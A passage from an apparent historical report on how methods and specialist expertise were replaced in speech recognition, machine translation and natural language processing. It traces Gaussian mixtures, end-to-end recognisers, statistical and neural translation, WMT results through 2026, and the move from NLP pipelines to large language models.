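Results on a second set of calls help explain why the earlier networks failed. The Gaussian system got 23.6% of words wrong, and a network with one hidden layer did worse, at 26.0%. Adding the neighbouring frames to its input reduced the error to 22.4%, and using seven layers reduced it to 17.1%. Better training labels and removing small weights reduced it to 16.1%.

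Hinton and colleagues collected error rates from five tasks:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (share of sentences with an error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with much more data) | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

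The gain was smallest on broadcast news, where IBM's Gaussian system used the full set of speaker adaptation and discriminative training techniques, and the network worked from the same adapted features. The older techniques evidently still helped a lot, but the network outperformed even a system that used all of them.

Some of that craft had existed only to suit Gaussian mixtures. Engineers preferred MFCCs partly because their values are roughly independent, which makes them much easier to model with bell curves. Networks don't need that independence. On TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences, their error rate in identifying speech sounds was 22.4% with MFCCs and 20.7% with plainer measurements of the energy in each frequency band. *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) examined other feature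 transforms that engineers had developed for Gaussian systems. According to Hinton and colleagues, such techniques, including the vocal tract adjustment, help shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because a deep network learns something similar in its lower layers.

In 2012, Google switched its voice search to neural networks from Gaussian mixtures, which Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, call the industry's "30-year old standard". But it kept Gaussian mixtures in the transcription feature of its telephone service until 2015. Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, says the feature had relied on them since its launch in 2009.

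### Speech groups did much of the replacing

The 2012 article had eleven authors from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto was one of the best-known neural network researchers. Li Deng, the second author, was an established speech specialist who had become a professor in 1989 and joined Microsoft in 1999. Hinton, Deng and Brian Kingsbury of IBM organised a conference session on the new methods, which they review in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications*.

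Slides from Microsoft Research (2013) list what the company's researchers added to the early academic work. The researchers replaced the networks' small set of context-independent output states with a large context-dependent set, built a very fast decoder for voice search, and did the engineering for large systems. The slides also credit academic interns.

The larger set of outputs was a speech engineer's idea, and it was essential. Toronto's first networks on TIMIT had outputs that represented each sound regardless of the sounds around it. On Bing voice search, networks did clearly better when their outputs were grouped triphone states, which take the neighbouring sounds into account. Speed was also an obstacle, because a network uses almost all its weights on every frame. One system needed 1.6 seconds of computing for each second of speech. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds by storing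 the weights less precisely and using special processor instructions.

Toronto's own speciality, generative pretraining, kept less of its value. Hinton's group had introduced this method, in which each layer first learns to model the sound without labels, and it revived interest in neural networks for speech. By 2012, however, Hinton and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the neighbouring frames and the grouped triphone states. Pretraining improved the Switchboard result by less than one percentage point, and choosing the starting weights carefully saved about as much training time as pretraining did. So after roughly three years, pretraining mattered less than the grouped triphone states, which the newcomers had taken from the old system.

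Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the total reduction in Switchboard errors at over 40% and called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field. Other groups had moved quickly. In his 2013 slides, *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, Yann LeCun, another leading neural network researcher, lists Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nuance and AT&T among those with deep learning projects.

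At least four of the eleven authors later helped remove more parts of the system they had described. Navdeep Jaitly co-wrote an early end-to-end paper in 2014, Andrew Senior worked on Google's next acoustic models, and Patrick Nguyen and Tara Sainath contributed to Google's 2019 speech recogniser for phones. These were prominent researchers at rich laboratories, so their careers are weak evidence about engineers elsewhere who had spent years tuning Gaussian mixtures.

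### From sound to letters

End-to-end systems train one network to turn sound into text, without phonemes or a pronunciation lexicon in between. This is difficult because a recording may have hundreds of frames and its transcript only a few dozen letters, and nobody has marked which frames go with which letter.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) solves this by letting the network output either a letter or a blank at every frame. A program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. With three frames, and a dash for the blank, five outputs give the word "at": *aat*, *att*, *at-*, *a-t* and *-at*. Training adds up the probabilities of all five and adjusts the weights to increase the total. Engineers who knew hidden Markov models would have recognised this calculation, because those models use the same kind of sum over paths. Training no longer required a Gaussian system to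 label the frames.

*Towards End-To-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves and Jaitly, 2014) tested the approach on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. The network was recurrent, so it carried information from one frame to the next. With no linguistic information, it got 27.3% of words wrong. A list of allowed words reduced this to 21.9%, and a trigram language model reduced it to 8.2%. The system no longer needed a phonetic dictionary, but the statistics of word sequences that IBM had pioneered still lowered the error rate by almost 14 percentage points.

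Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, trained a similar network at the Chinese company Baidu on far more speech. With 2,300 hours of speech, its error rate on a full set of test calls was 16.0%, against 18.4% for the best hybrid with a published result on that set. With only 300 hours, the error rate was 25.9%, no better than that of a Gaussian system. Its lead over hybrids was also not clear-cut, because another hybrid had already reached 10.4% on the easier half of the calls, where Deep Speech's error rate was between 12% and 13%.

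Baidu's team wrote that their system needed no hand-designed components for speaker variation, although for these calls they did adjust the features for each speaker. They also kept a language model that counted short word sequences. Without it, the network wrote "arther n tickets for the game" for "are there any tickets for the game". The system chose the text *c* with the highest value of

log P(*c*|*x*) + α log P_LM(*c*) + β × (number of words in *c*)

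where P_LM is the language model's probability and the developers tuned α and β on separate data. IBM's division between sound and language had survived in an altered form.

Researchers began putting some of their knowledge about speech into the training data instead of the program. People raise and change their voices in noisy places, which phoneticians call the Lombard effect, but most recordings come from quiet rooms. The Baidu team therefore recorded people reading while loud noise played in their headphones. The team also mixed thousands of short noise clips into clean recordings, because a network might memorise a few hours of repeated noise. Training with the added noise cut the error rate on noisy test sentences from 28.7% to 22.6%.

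Sak, Senior and colleagues at Google matched their best hidden Markov system with networks first trained by CTC (*Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, 2015). Making the outputs depend on neighbouring sounds still helped, so the idea behind triphones outlasted the hidden Markov states. Researchers took longer to remove lexicons without losing accuracy. *Who Needs Words*, a later paper from Facebook, reports that a system using only letters achieved competitive error rates on two standard collections of read speech and did better on words that a lexicon would have missed.

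Meanwhile, engineers were learning a new craft. *Advances in All-Neural Speech Recognition (2016)* describes ways to start and stabilise the training of CTC networks, and a second network that cleans up the first one's output.

### Google's phone keyboard in 2019

In March 2019 Google began using an end-to-end recogniser in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Schalkwyk (2019) explains in *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer* that the company's server system searched a decoding graph of almost 2 gigabytes, too big for a phone. The replacement was one network that wrote out letters as the user spoke. It was as accurate as the server system and took up 450 megabytes, and engineers then compressed it to 80. The first release covered only American English on Google's own Pixel phones.

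The components disappeared at different times:

| Component | When developers dropped it |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures for scoring sounds | 2011 in the Switchboard hybrid; 2012 in Google voice search; 2015 in Google Voice |
| MFCC features | By 2012 in Google's network for Voice Input |
| Frame labels from a Gaussian system | 2014 in the first strong end-to-end systems |
| Hidden Markov states | 2014 in end-to-end research; 2015 in Google voice search |
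| Triphones | Context still helped Google's models in 2015; gone from Gboard in 2019 |
| Pronunciation lexicon | 2014 in research; 2019 in Gboard |
| Decoding graph and separate language model | 2019 in Gboard |

Most of the product dates come from Google because it announced its changes, and other companies may have moved earlier or later. Speaker adaptation is harder to date. In 2014, Baidu used none in its own noise tests but kept a simple form of it for the telephone calls.

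### Whisper and the speech models of 2026

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, made it common to start from a large pretrained speech model. Developers can adapt such a model to one language or attach a new output stage instead of building a recogniser from scratch. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems in figures updated to March 2026, and 32% of the open models among them derive from Whisper.

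A system from the company Cohere was the most accurate on short English recordings, with an average word error rate of 5.42%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper Large v3. These figures are averages over eight test sets, some of them audiobooks, and the scoring ignores fillers such as "um", so they are not comparable with the Switchboard results. The paper's breakdown of the open models by design has no category for Gaussian mixtures or for hidden Markov models, which many respondents to the 2003 survey had expected to last for good.

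IBM ranked third with 5.52%. Its model connects an audio network to a large language model already trained on text. Five other open systems in the top ten do the same. The language model does roughly what trigrams did in the systems Jelinek's group built.

CTC, new to most speech engineers in 2014, has itself fallen behind on accuracy. The best system that relies on it ranked 34th, with 7.40%. CTC is still useful for its speed. That system transcribed about 2,730 seconds of audio per second, compared with 525 for Cohere's.

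## Machine translation: three changes of method since 1988

Since 1988, developers of translation programs have changed their basic method three times, moving from hand-written rules to statistics, then to neural networks built for translation, and most recently to general-purpose language models. The task has hardly changed, and since 2006 an annual competition, WMT (now the Conference on Machine Translation), has compared the best systems. Translation is therefore a good case for measuring how quickly a developer's knowledge goes out of date.

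### Dictionaries and transfer rules

The leading translation programs of the 1980s followed rules that people had written. To turn "the black cat" into French, a program looked up each word in a dictionary and worked out that "black" describes "cat". It then moved the adjective after the noun by applying a transfer rule, which converts a structure in one language into a structure in the other. Finally, it made the article and adjective agree with the masculine noun, which gave "le chat noir".

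Most of the work went into handling exceptions. "The big cat" is "le gros chat", with the adjective before the noun, so the program also needed a list of adjectives that don't move. It had to translate "bank" as "banque" if it holds money and "rive" if it borders a river. Linguists and programmers spent years on a single language pair, and much of what they wrote worked in only one direction, while translating between any two of ten languages involves 90 directions. Systran, the best-known of these systems, dated from 1968, and the European Commission had used it since 1976.

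### IBM's proposal and the COLING review

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and Robert Mercer were looking for new uses for IBM's speech methods. As Jelinek tells it, they came up with two candidates on their after-lunch walks, translation and the stock market, and started on translation in 1987. They reused the noisy-channel formula from speech recognition, treating a French sentence *F* as a distorted version of an English sentence *E* and searching for the *E* that maximises P(*F*|*E*) × P(*E*).

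The group translated into English so they could judge the results themselves. They chose French because it is fairly close to English and the Canadian parliament published its proceedings in both languages. None of them spoke French, so they took a two-week course, which would hardly have been enough to start a rule-based project.

IBM's researchers sent their first results to COLING, a conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer replied on 1 March 1988 that the field had universally recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The idea was indeed old, since the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested it in 1949. But nobody in 1950 had millions of computer-readable translated sentences, so the early verdict was weak evidence about what IBM could do in 1988.

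### Word alignment with two sentences

To estimate P(*F*|*E*), a program needs to know which French word goes with which English word, and the parliamentary records didn't mark this. IBM's alignment models inferred it from the sentence pairs alone. Take a corpus of two pairs:

- the house / la maison
- the flower / la fleur

At first the program treats all pairings within a sentence as equally likely. It assigns half a count of "la" to "the" and half to "house", and splits "maison" the same way. Over both sentences, "the" has a count of 1 for "la" and 0.5 each for "maison" and "fleur". Dividing by the total of 2 gives P(la|the) = 0.5 and P(maison|the) = P(fleur|the) = 0.25. "House" has equal counts for "la" and "maison", so P(maison|house) is also 0.5.

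The program then divides the words again, using these new probabilities. "Maison" has a probability of 0.25 given "the" and 0.5 given "house", so two thirds of it now goes to "house". After three rounds, P(la|the) is 0.69 and P(maison|house) is 0.64, and with more rounds both approach 1. The program has built a small dictionary without anyone supplying word translations. IBM's later models also estimated how words change position and how many French words one English word produces, as when "not" becomes "ne … pas".

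### Phrase tables and two trillion words

By 2003 researchers had moved from single words to phrases, meaning any short run of words. They used the word alignments to cut matching phrases out of parallel text (texts with their translations) and stored them in a large table with their probabilities. "Raining cats and dogs" could then go straight to its French equivalent. To choose among possible translations, the program calculated

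score = λ₁*h*₁ + λ₂*h*₂ + … + λₙ*h*ₙ

Each *h* measures one property of a candidate, such as the log-probability of its phrases, its log-probability under the language model, or how far its phrases have moved. The λs are weights.

Engineers needed a lot of skill to make this design work. They had to decide how long phrases could be, how to reconcile alignments made in the two directions, and which measurements to add. Some rearranged German sentences before translation to put the verbs where they would appear in English. Franz Och had invented the standard procedure for setting the weights, which adjusted them to raise the BLEU score directly. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

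Och joined Google in 2004 and gave a talk at a workshop the next year. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) describes the talk from the memory of a co-author who was there. Och showed a chart in which translation quality rose by a similar amount each time the training text doubled, up to well over a trillion words. Many in the audience felt that years of their research had just become irrelevant. Och himself had co-invented several of the main techniques being displaced.

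The language model Google published in 2007 used 2 trillion words. Its engineers named its smoothing method "stupid backoff" because it was so crude. If a word sequence was missing from the counts, the program used a shorter sequence and multiplied the result by 0.4. As the amount of text grew, the results came close to those of the best traditional smoothing. Much of the smoothing craft that IBM had taught in its courses had lost its value through scaling alone, without a change in the basic method.

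Researchers also spent much of the decade adding grammar and meaning to statistical systems. This often helped when training text was scarce, and Google tested the promising ideas at full scale. But according to Saphra and colleagues, Google's statistical system was still a phrase-based lookup table when Google retired it, and the work on grammar and meaning produced no lasting inventions.

The point when statistical systems overtook rule-based ones is hard to date exactly. In a US government evaluation in 1993, IBM's statistical system scored 0.58 for fluency against 0.54 for Systran's rule-based one, but 0.67 against 0.74 for preserving the meaning. 1993 is therefore a reasonable date for the first competitive result. Google's statistical system won a government evaluation in 2005, and Google stopped using Systran for most languages in 2007, so the change took 12 to 14 years from 1993.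 The BLEU metric may have made statistical systems look dominant too early, because it rewards matching short phrases, which phrase-based systems were built to do. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues found that people preferred Systran's output to that of statistical systems with higher BLEU scores.

### Neural translation, 2014 to 2016

A neural translation system uses one network to read the source sentence and another to write the translation a word at a time, and developers train the two together. From 2014 many systems also used attention, which gives every source word a weight before the network writes each word of the translation. The weights add up to 1. When the network writes "maison", most of the weight should fall on "house". These weights are close to IBM's alignments, but the network learns them as it learns to translate, so developers no longer need a separate alignment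 program.

Saphra and colleagues trace the neural translation design that pairs a reading network with a writing network to 1997, and the first use of a neural language model in a statistical translation system to 2006. Such models attracted little interest for almost a decade, until graphics processors made large networks practical.

Results on the English–French test from WMT 2014 show how quickly neural systems then improved:

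| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase-based system, 2014 | 33.3 |
| Google's first neural system, 2014 | 34.8 |
| The same network choosing among phrase-based translations, 2014 | 36.5 |
| Best phrase-based system, 2014 | 37.0 |
| Google's neural system, 2016 | 41.2 |

Google switched its public service to neural translation in 2016 and reported that the new system made about 60% fewer errors on average. The figure measures how much of the gap between the old phrase-based system and human translators the new system closed. For Chinese to English, people rated the old system 3.69 out of 6, the neural system 4.26 and human translations 4.64, so the neural system closed 0.57 of the 0.95-point gap, or 60%. The test used isolated, fairly simple sentences, which probably made the new system look better than it was.

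At WMT 2016, the University of Edinburgh's neural systems were best or joint best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered, among systems restricted to the organisers' training data. Neural translation had gone from its first competitive result to dominance in about two years. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that relies on attention throughout. It scored 28.4 BLEU on the 2014 English–German test, compared with 26.3 for Google's 2016 system.

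### General language models since 2023

The WMT organisers titled their 2023 report "LLMs [large language models] are here but not quite there yet", and in the next year's title they declared that the LLM era had arrived. In that second report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) still placed human translations in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs, but found English–Spanish machine translation close to flawless.

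By the 2025 competition, language models had overtaken dedicated translation engines for most major languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finishing in the top group for 14 language pairs, while human translations did so for only 6 of 15. Dranch, a co-author of that report, adds in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025) that the dedicated neural engines of Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task. The shift to language models had again taken about two years.

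Translation specialists still had work to do in 2025, when most of the 36 entrants used language models, usually after training them further for translation. By 2026 that training had become optional. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry that involved no training. The team asked two commercial models to translate each text and then improve the result seven times. One of the models compared the eight versions in pairs and picked the one that won most often. Christof Monz, a member of the team, had written the first WMT report with Philipp Koehn in 2006, when phrase-based systems were the state of the art.

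Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) found in *In the Blind* that the Amsterdam entry was among the six strongest at WMT 2026. Their own entry used automatic metrics to choose among translations from seven models. When it chose GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, human judges scored the result within about two points (out of 100) of the leaders. When it chose one of the five smaller open models, most of them specialised for translation, the result was 14 to 17 points behind. These texts were not a random sample, but they should have favoured the smaller models, because the metrics had rated those models' translations best. Human translators working from scratch came first overall.

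Some developers still build dedicated models. Lumen, another of the six, is a translation model with only 14 billion parameters. Its developers used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) reports that it averaged 4.60 out of 5 in its developers' own tests, against 4.63 for GPT-5.5. Developers also still use rules where there is little text to learn from. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists Flammie Pirinen's system for Northern Sámi and English, made by combining existing dictionaries and translating rules. Other entrants gave language models dictionaries or explicit grammatical knowledge.

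| Change | First competitive result | Dominance | What developers discarded | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to statistics | 1993 | 2005–2007 | Transfer rules and hand-written dictionaries, except for languages with little text | Human judging; some grammar, for example to reorder German |
| Statistics to neural translation | 2014 | 2016 | Phrase tables, separate alignment and language models, hand-chosen measurements | Parallel text, BLEU, the WMT tests, human judging |
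| Neural translation to general models | 2023 | 2025 | The need to train a separate translation network | Parallel text for further training, the WMT tests, human judging |

### Which problems outlasted the methods

Saphra and colleagues looked at the years after Och's talk to learn what language researchers could still usefully work on after ChatGPT. They argue that gaps in computing power are temporary, that many applications lack data, that evaluation remains unsolved, and that speculative methods are worth pursuing. They had an interest in the answer because their own field was under threat, but the WMT results since then allow a partial test.

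Their claim about computing power has held up only in part. After 2005, companies with large computers led translation into English. In 2013 an academic group won with modest hardware and KenLM, an efficient program for building language models. In 2026 the Amsterdam team also matched the leaders, but it did so by paying to use two companies' models, so a small group could compete on results without being able to build a comparable model itself.

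The shortage of data continues. Lumen's translations mostly scored 4.6 or higher for quality, but only 4.12 from English to Northern Sámi and 4.24 from English to Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps.

Evaluating translations has become harder, as Saphra and colleagues expected, because the remaining errors are subtler. In 2025, automatic scores ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for all but one language pair, yet human judges rated it well below the leaders. Wu and colleagues tested whether metrics could pick the best of eight translations from that year's competition. A random pick would be right 12.5% of the time. For English to Chinese, the metric that agreed best with human rankings was right 14.1% of the time, and GPT-5.4, comparing translations in pairs, about 20%. Metrics can also fail in cruder ways. Before Kanojia and colleagues added a language check, their metrics had chosen fluent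 Russian for 51 of 198 texts that should have been in Kazakh.

Human judgement is not a fixed standard either. At WMT 2026, people who corrected machine translations ranked eighth when every passage had equal weight and second when every document did. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also reports that rankings change with the scoring method, and that machine systems now surpass the human reference on accuracy. Automatic judges can rank human translations differently from human judges. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language-model judge gave translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3, while human judges ranked them first.

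The advice to pursue speculative methods is harder to test. Neural translation is a good past example of such a method succeeding, but general language models were already overtaking dedicated translation systems when the paper appeared, and no later method has yet displaced language models at WMT.

Expertise in evaluating translations can also lose value, even though translations still need to be evaluated. Specialists had replaced BLEU with neural metrics trained on human ratings. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that these metrics no longer track human judgement well, and Cohere, the company that developed it, used a general language model as the judge instead.

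## Natural language processing: from grammars and annotated text to large language models

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to analyse or produce text. Its tasks include translating, answering questions, finding the names in a news story and deciding whether a review is favourable. Until about 2020, specialists usually built a separate system for each task. A single language model now does nearly all of them in response to a written request.

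### Grammars and lexicons around 1985

A specialist in 1985 typically wrote a grammar and a lexicon by hand. Many used unification grammars, in which each word has a list of properties and the program joins two phrases only if it can merge, or unify, their lists without contradiction. The entry for "dogs" might list noun, third person and plural, while the entry for "barks" requires a third-person singular subject. Unification fails for "dogs barks" because the subject can't be both plural and singular. It can also supply missing properties: if the lexicon doesn't specify whether "sheep" is singular or plural, the program takes the plural from the verb in "the sheep sleep".

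The same operation could check which objects a verb allows, or link a question word to the gap it leaves later in the sentence. But people had to write every entry and rule, and a long sentence could have hundreds of permitted analyses, with no way to tell which was most likely. Other specialists worked on meaning, either translating sentences into logical formulas or giving programs enough knowledge of everyday situations to follow a short story.

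### Probability arrives in 1988

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, measured how these specialities rose and fell across about 12,500 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which covers the field's main conferences and its journal. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers and treats each paper as a mixture of these groups. The researchers first ran the model with 100 topics and kept 36, then added 10 topics defined by words they chose themselves and ran it again starting from those 46. The most frequent words in the topic they labelled "unification" are "feature", "structure" and "grammar".

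For a year with *C* papers, they calculated

share of a topic = (1/*C*) × Σ (fraction of each paper's words that belong to the topic)

If a year had three papers, and 50%, 10% and 0% of their words belonged to the probabilistic topic, its share would be 20%.

Work on syntactic structure peaked around 1985 and work on unification around 1990. Probabilistic models, which eventually replaced unification, began to rise in about 1988, while work on unification was still growing. Research on meaning fell steeply from 1978 to 2001.

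The new methods came largely from speech recognition. Of the ten 1988 papers that scored highest on probabilistic models and classification, six were about speech or had authors who had already published on speech recognition. Five of the ten appeared at COLING and only one at ACL's own annual conference. One of the COLING papers was IBM's on statistical translation, which the conference evidently accepted despite the hostile review.

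Word counts can mislead, however. The speech recognition topic rose sharply between 1989 and 1994 because the archive includes a series of DARPA workshops from those years. A topic's share also can't show whether established researchers changed their approach or newcomers simply outnumbered them. But other evidence in the study supports the same conclusion. EMNLP, a conference that grew out of a workshop on very large text collections, began with a narrow range of topics, and by 2006 its mix of topics was almost the same as ACL's.

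### One sentence through the pipeline of 2010

By 2010, specialists were writing far fewer rules. They put their knowledge of grammar into treebanks and other annotated text, and into hand-designed features for the programs that learned from that text. They joined several of these programs into a pipeline, in which later programs used the output of earlier ones. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes the best components of the time.

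Take the sentence "Eliza wanted her cast out." Eliza may want a plaster cast removed, or she may want a woman expelled. A typical pipeline would process it like this:

1. The tagger gives every word one of 45 parts of speech. For "cast" its features include the word itself, its neighbours and the tags of nearby words. The program has learned a weight for each feature from about 912,000 tagged words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Suppose the weights for "noun" are 1.2 for the word "cast", 0.9 for "her" before it and −0.4 for "out" after it, a total of 1.7. If "participle" gets 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.5, the tagger chooses "noun".
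2. The parser builds a tree. Since "cast" is now a noun, it groups "her cast" into a noun phrase.
3. The name finder labels "Eliza" as a person, using the capital letter, the tags and a gazetteer, which is a long list of known names. One leading system scored 88.31 out of 100 with a gazetteer and 86.84 without.
4. The semantic role labeller works out who did what. Its features include the path through the tree from each phrase to the verb, and whether the verb is active or passive. It marks Eliza as the one who wants and "her cast out" as the thing wanted.
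5. A final classifier uses all of this for the actual task, such as deciding whether the text is about a medical matter.

If the writer meant that Eliza wanted a woman expelled, the tagger's mistake in the first step causes errors in the later steps. The role labeller doesn't identify who was cast out, because "cast" wasn't tagged as a verb. Engineers knew this problem well. The best role labeller in a 2005 competition compared six alternative trees for each sentence, which made it very slow.

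Much of a specialist's skill lay in choosing features. One research group added 12 new types of feature for semantic roles, with 25 variants in all. Collobert and colleagues noticed that the best systems for harder tasks used more engineered features than those for easier ones. A specialist in 2010 could reasonably expect deeper language understanding to require even more of this work.

### The same sentence in one prompt

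In *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, revised 2025), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes gave four language models the sentence about Eliza. They asked the models whether it was ambiguous and, if so, to produce a tree for each reading.

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, explained both readings of an ambiguous sentence containing "her cast out" and drew a syntax tree for each. It made some unusual choices, such as calling "out" an adjective, but the researchers judged the analysis correct overall. Older models did worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the ambiguity but labelled "her cast" or "her cast out" as a noun phrase in both trees, and GPT-4's trees were too confused to interpret.

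The request for trees was unusual, because most people who used a pipeline wanted the final result, and the tags and trees were just steps towards it. A user can now ask a model directly whether Eliza's note concerns a medical matter. Nobody has to choose features for "cast", and the model can keep both readings open until the context settles which is meant. Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2024), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, looked for built-in grammar in the published account of how Meta trained Llama 3.1 and found none.

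### Word vectors and the "painfully acquired expertise"

Researchers dropped the parts of the pipeline over about a decade. Collobert and colleagues made an early attempt to do without its features. They represented each word by a vector, a list of 50 numbers that a neural network adjusted during training. The network was trained on 852 million words of unlabelled text to score a real stretch of text higher than the same stretch with its middle word replaced at random. Words that fit the same places ended up with similar vectors. The nearest neighbours of "France" were "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany", and those of "scratched" were "nailed", "smashed" and "punched".

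The researchers then trained the network on four standard tasks. The scores below are the percentage of words labeled correctly for tagging and, for the other tasks, a measure that accounts for both missed and false answers.

| Task | Established system with hand-designed features | Network, annotated text only | Network, with vectors from unlabelled text | Network, with a few features added back |
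|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.24 | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.29 |
| Short phrases | 94.29 | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.32 |
| Names | 89.31 | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.59 |
| Semantic roles | 77.92 | 70.99 | 74.15 | 75.49 |

The unlabelled text closed 92% of the gap between the plain network and the established system for names but only 46% for semantic roles, so the older expertise was still worth most on the hardest task. However, the network labelled the roles in the test set in 51 seconds, while the system with six trees needed 6,253.

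Collobert and colleagues themselves asked why the field should forget "this painfully acquired expertise" in features and painfully acquire the skill of training networks instead. They answered that expertise in a single task doesn't carry over to others, though they acknowledged that their networks owed much to earlier work on specific tasks. They also noted that most of the technology they used was ten years old, but that on a computer from ten years earlier the training run would only now be finishing.

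Word vectors became popular after 2013. According to Goldberg's tutorial *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015), networks could sometimes replace the old classifiers almost directly, but there was often a strong barrier to entry. Specialists had less need to invent combinations of features or compile classes of similar words, but they still had to design a network for each task and collect annotated text to train it.

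### A "flash in the pan"

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers, several of whom remembered being unimpressed by Google's transformer when it appeared in 2017. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University heard one of its inventors stress, almost as a provocation, that the design used no insights from language. She recalled the audience deciding it was "all just hacks". Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, was on a research team that considered studying transformers and concluded they were "clearly just a flash in the pan".

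Ray Mooney, who runs the AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, led a reading group on the paper. He found it interesting but no breakthrough, and he still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language. He had not realised what a wrong model could do with enough data. His student Nazneen Rajani remembers that she and others in the group saw the paper as a turning point. These people were recalling events from eight years earlier, and those who were right may be more likely to remember it, but Mooney and McCoy describe their own lack of foresight.

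Google released BERT, a transformer for analysing text, in October 2018. Google's developers trained it by hiding some of the words in a text and having it predict them from the words on both sides. Other researchers could then add a small output layer and train the network briefly on annotated examples of their own task. They no longer needed a separate tagger and parser to supply features, or a new network design for each task. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, recalls that many projects "were dropped on the floor".

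Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, found that 46.7% of the 2021 papers in ACL's archive cited BERT, though citing it doesn't always mean using it. Only two other papers had ever reached 20% in one year: the transformer paper, with 27% in 2021, and GloVe, a set of word vectors, with 21% in 2019.

The team also interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, who described a recurring cycle. After an important paper, people rush to apply the new method to every task, and once the easy results run out, they study its flaws and look for something new. One interviewee recalled people working to improve part-of-speech tagging for about 20 years, whereas models now "solve" many new benchmarks within a few years or even months. When asked what "solved" meant, most interviewees qualified the claim, saying that a dataset could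 be solved but a problem rarely or never could.

Shared software also reduced the advantage of experience. Interviewees said new students used to need six months to get started and now needed a few weeks. One interviewee had spent about 90% of their time re-implementing other people's papers. But ready-made tools can hide mistakes, and someone who knew the details could still catch errors that a newcomer would miss. One interviewee found that an unstated assumption in a widely shared evaluation program had greatly inflated the scores on a well-known dataset. The sample leaves out most people for whom the changes went badly, because the team recruited researchers with at least three publications, nearly all at Western institutions.

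### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. It was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, and a user could get it to do a new task by describing the task in a few lines of English. For many tasks, a specialist no longer had to collect thousands of annotated examples and train a model on them.

Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania, who had also worked on translation, got early access to GPT-3. He tried it on the problems his recent doctoral students had written their dissertations on, and his impression was that he could redo in a month what had taken a student five years. He describes the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts, who chairs linguistics at Stanford, set out to expose GPT-3's weaknesses with logic questions and had to admit to his group that it was "much more than a party trick". Yejin Choi, who studies common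 sense in machines, found only about two thirds of GPT-3's commonsense statements good, though the figure for GPT-2 had been close to zero.

Most NLP researchers surveyed in May and June 2022 did not expect scaling to be enough to solve the field's important problems. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, with any computation and data that might exist this century, could solve practically any important NLP problem, though respondents had guessed that 47% would. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 61% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on recent linguistics or cognitive science.

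None of these answers has been strictly refuted, since "any important problem" is a high bar and 2030 has not arrived. The survey also over-represented Americans and Twitter users. Still, many specialists expected knowledge like theirs to become central to system-building again, and it has not done so in the four years since.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. According to Lupyan's *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the public had cared little about GPT-3 because a model trained only to predict text is poor at conversation. OpenAI fixed this with further training. ChatGPT was less of a shock to researchers who had already tried GPT-3, such as Callison-Burch, than to many others. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading NLP conference a week later, he heard someone ask whether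 it would be the last one.

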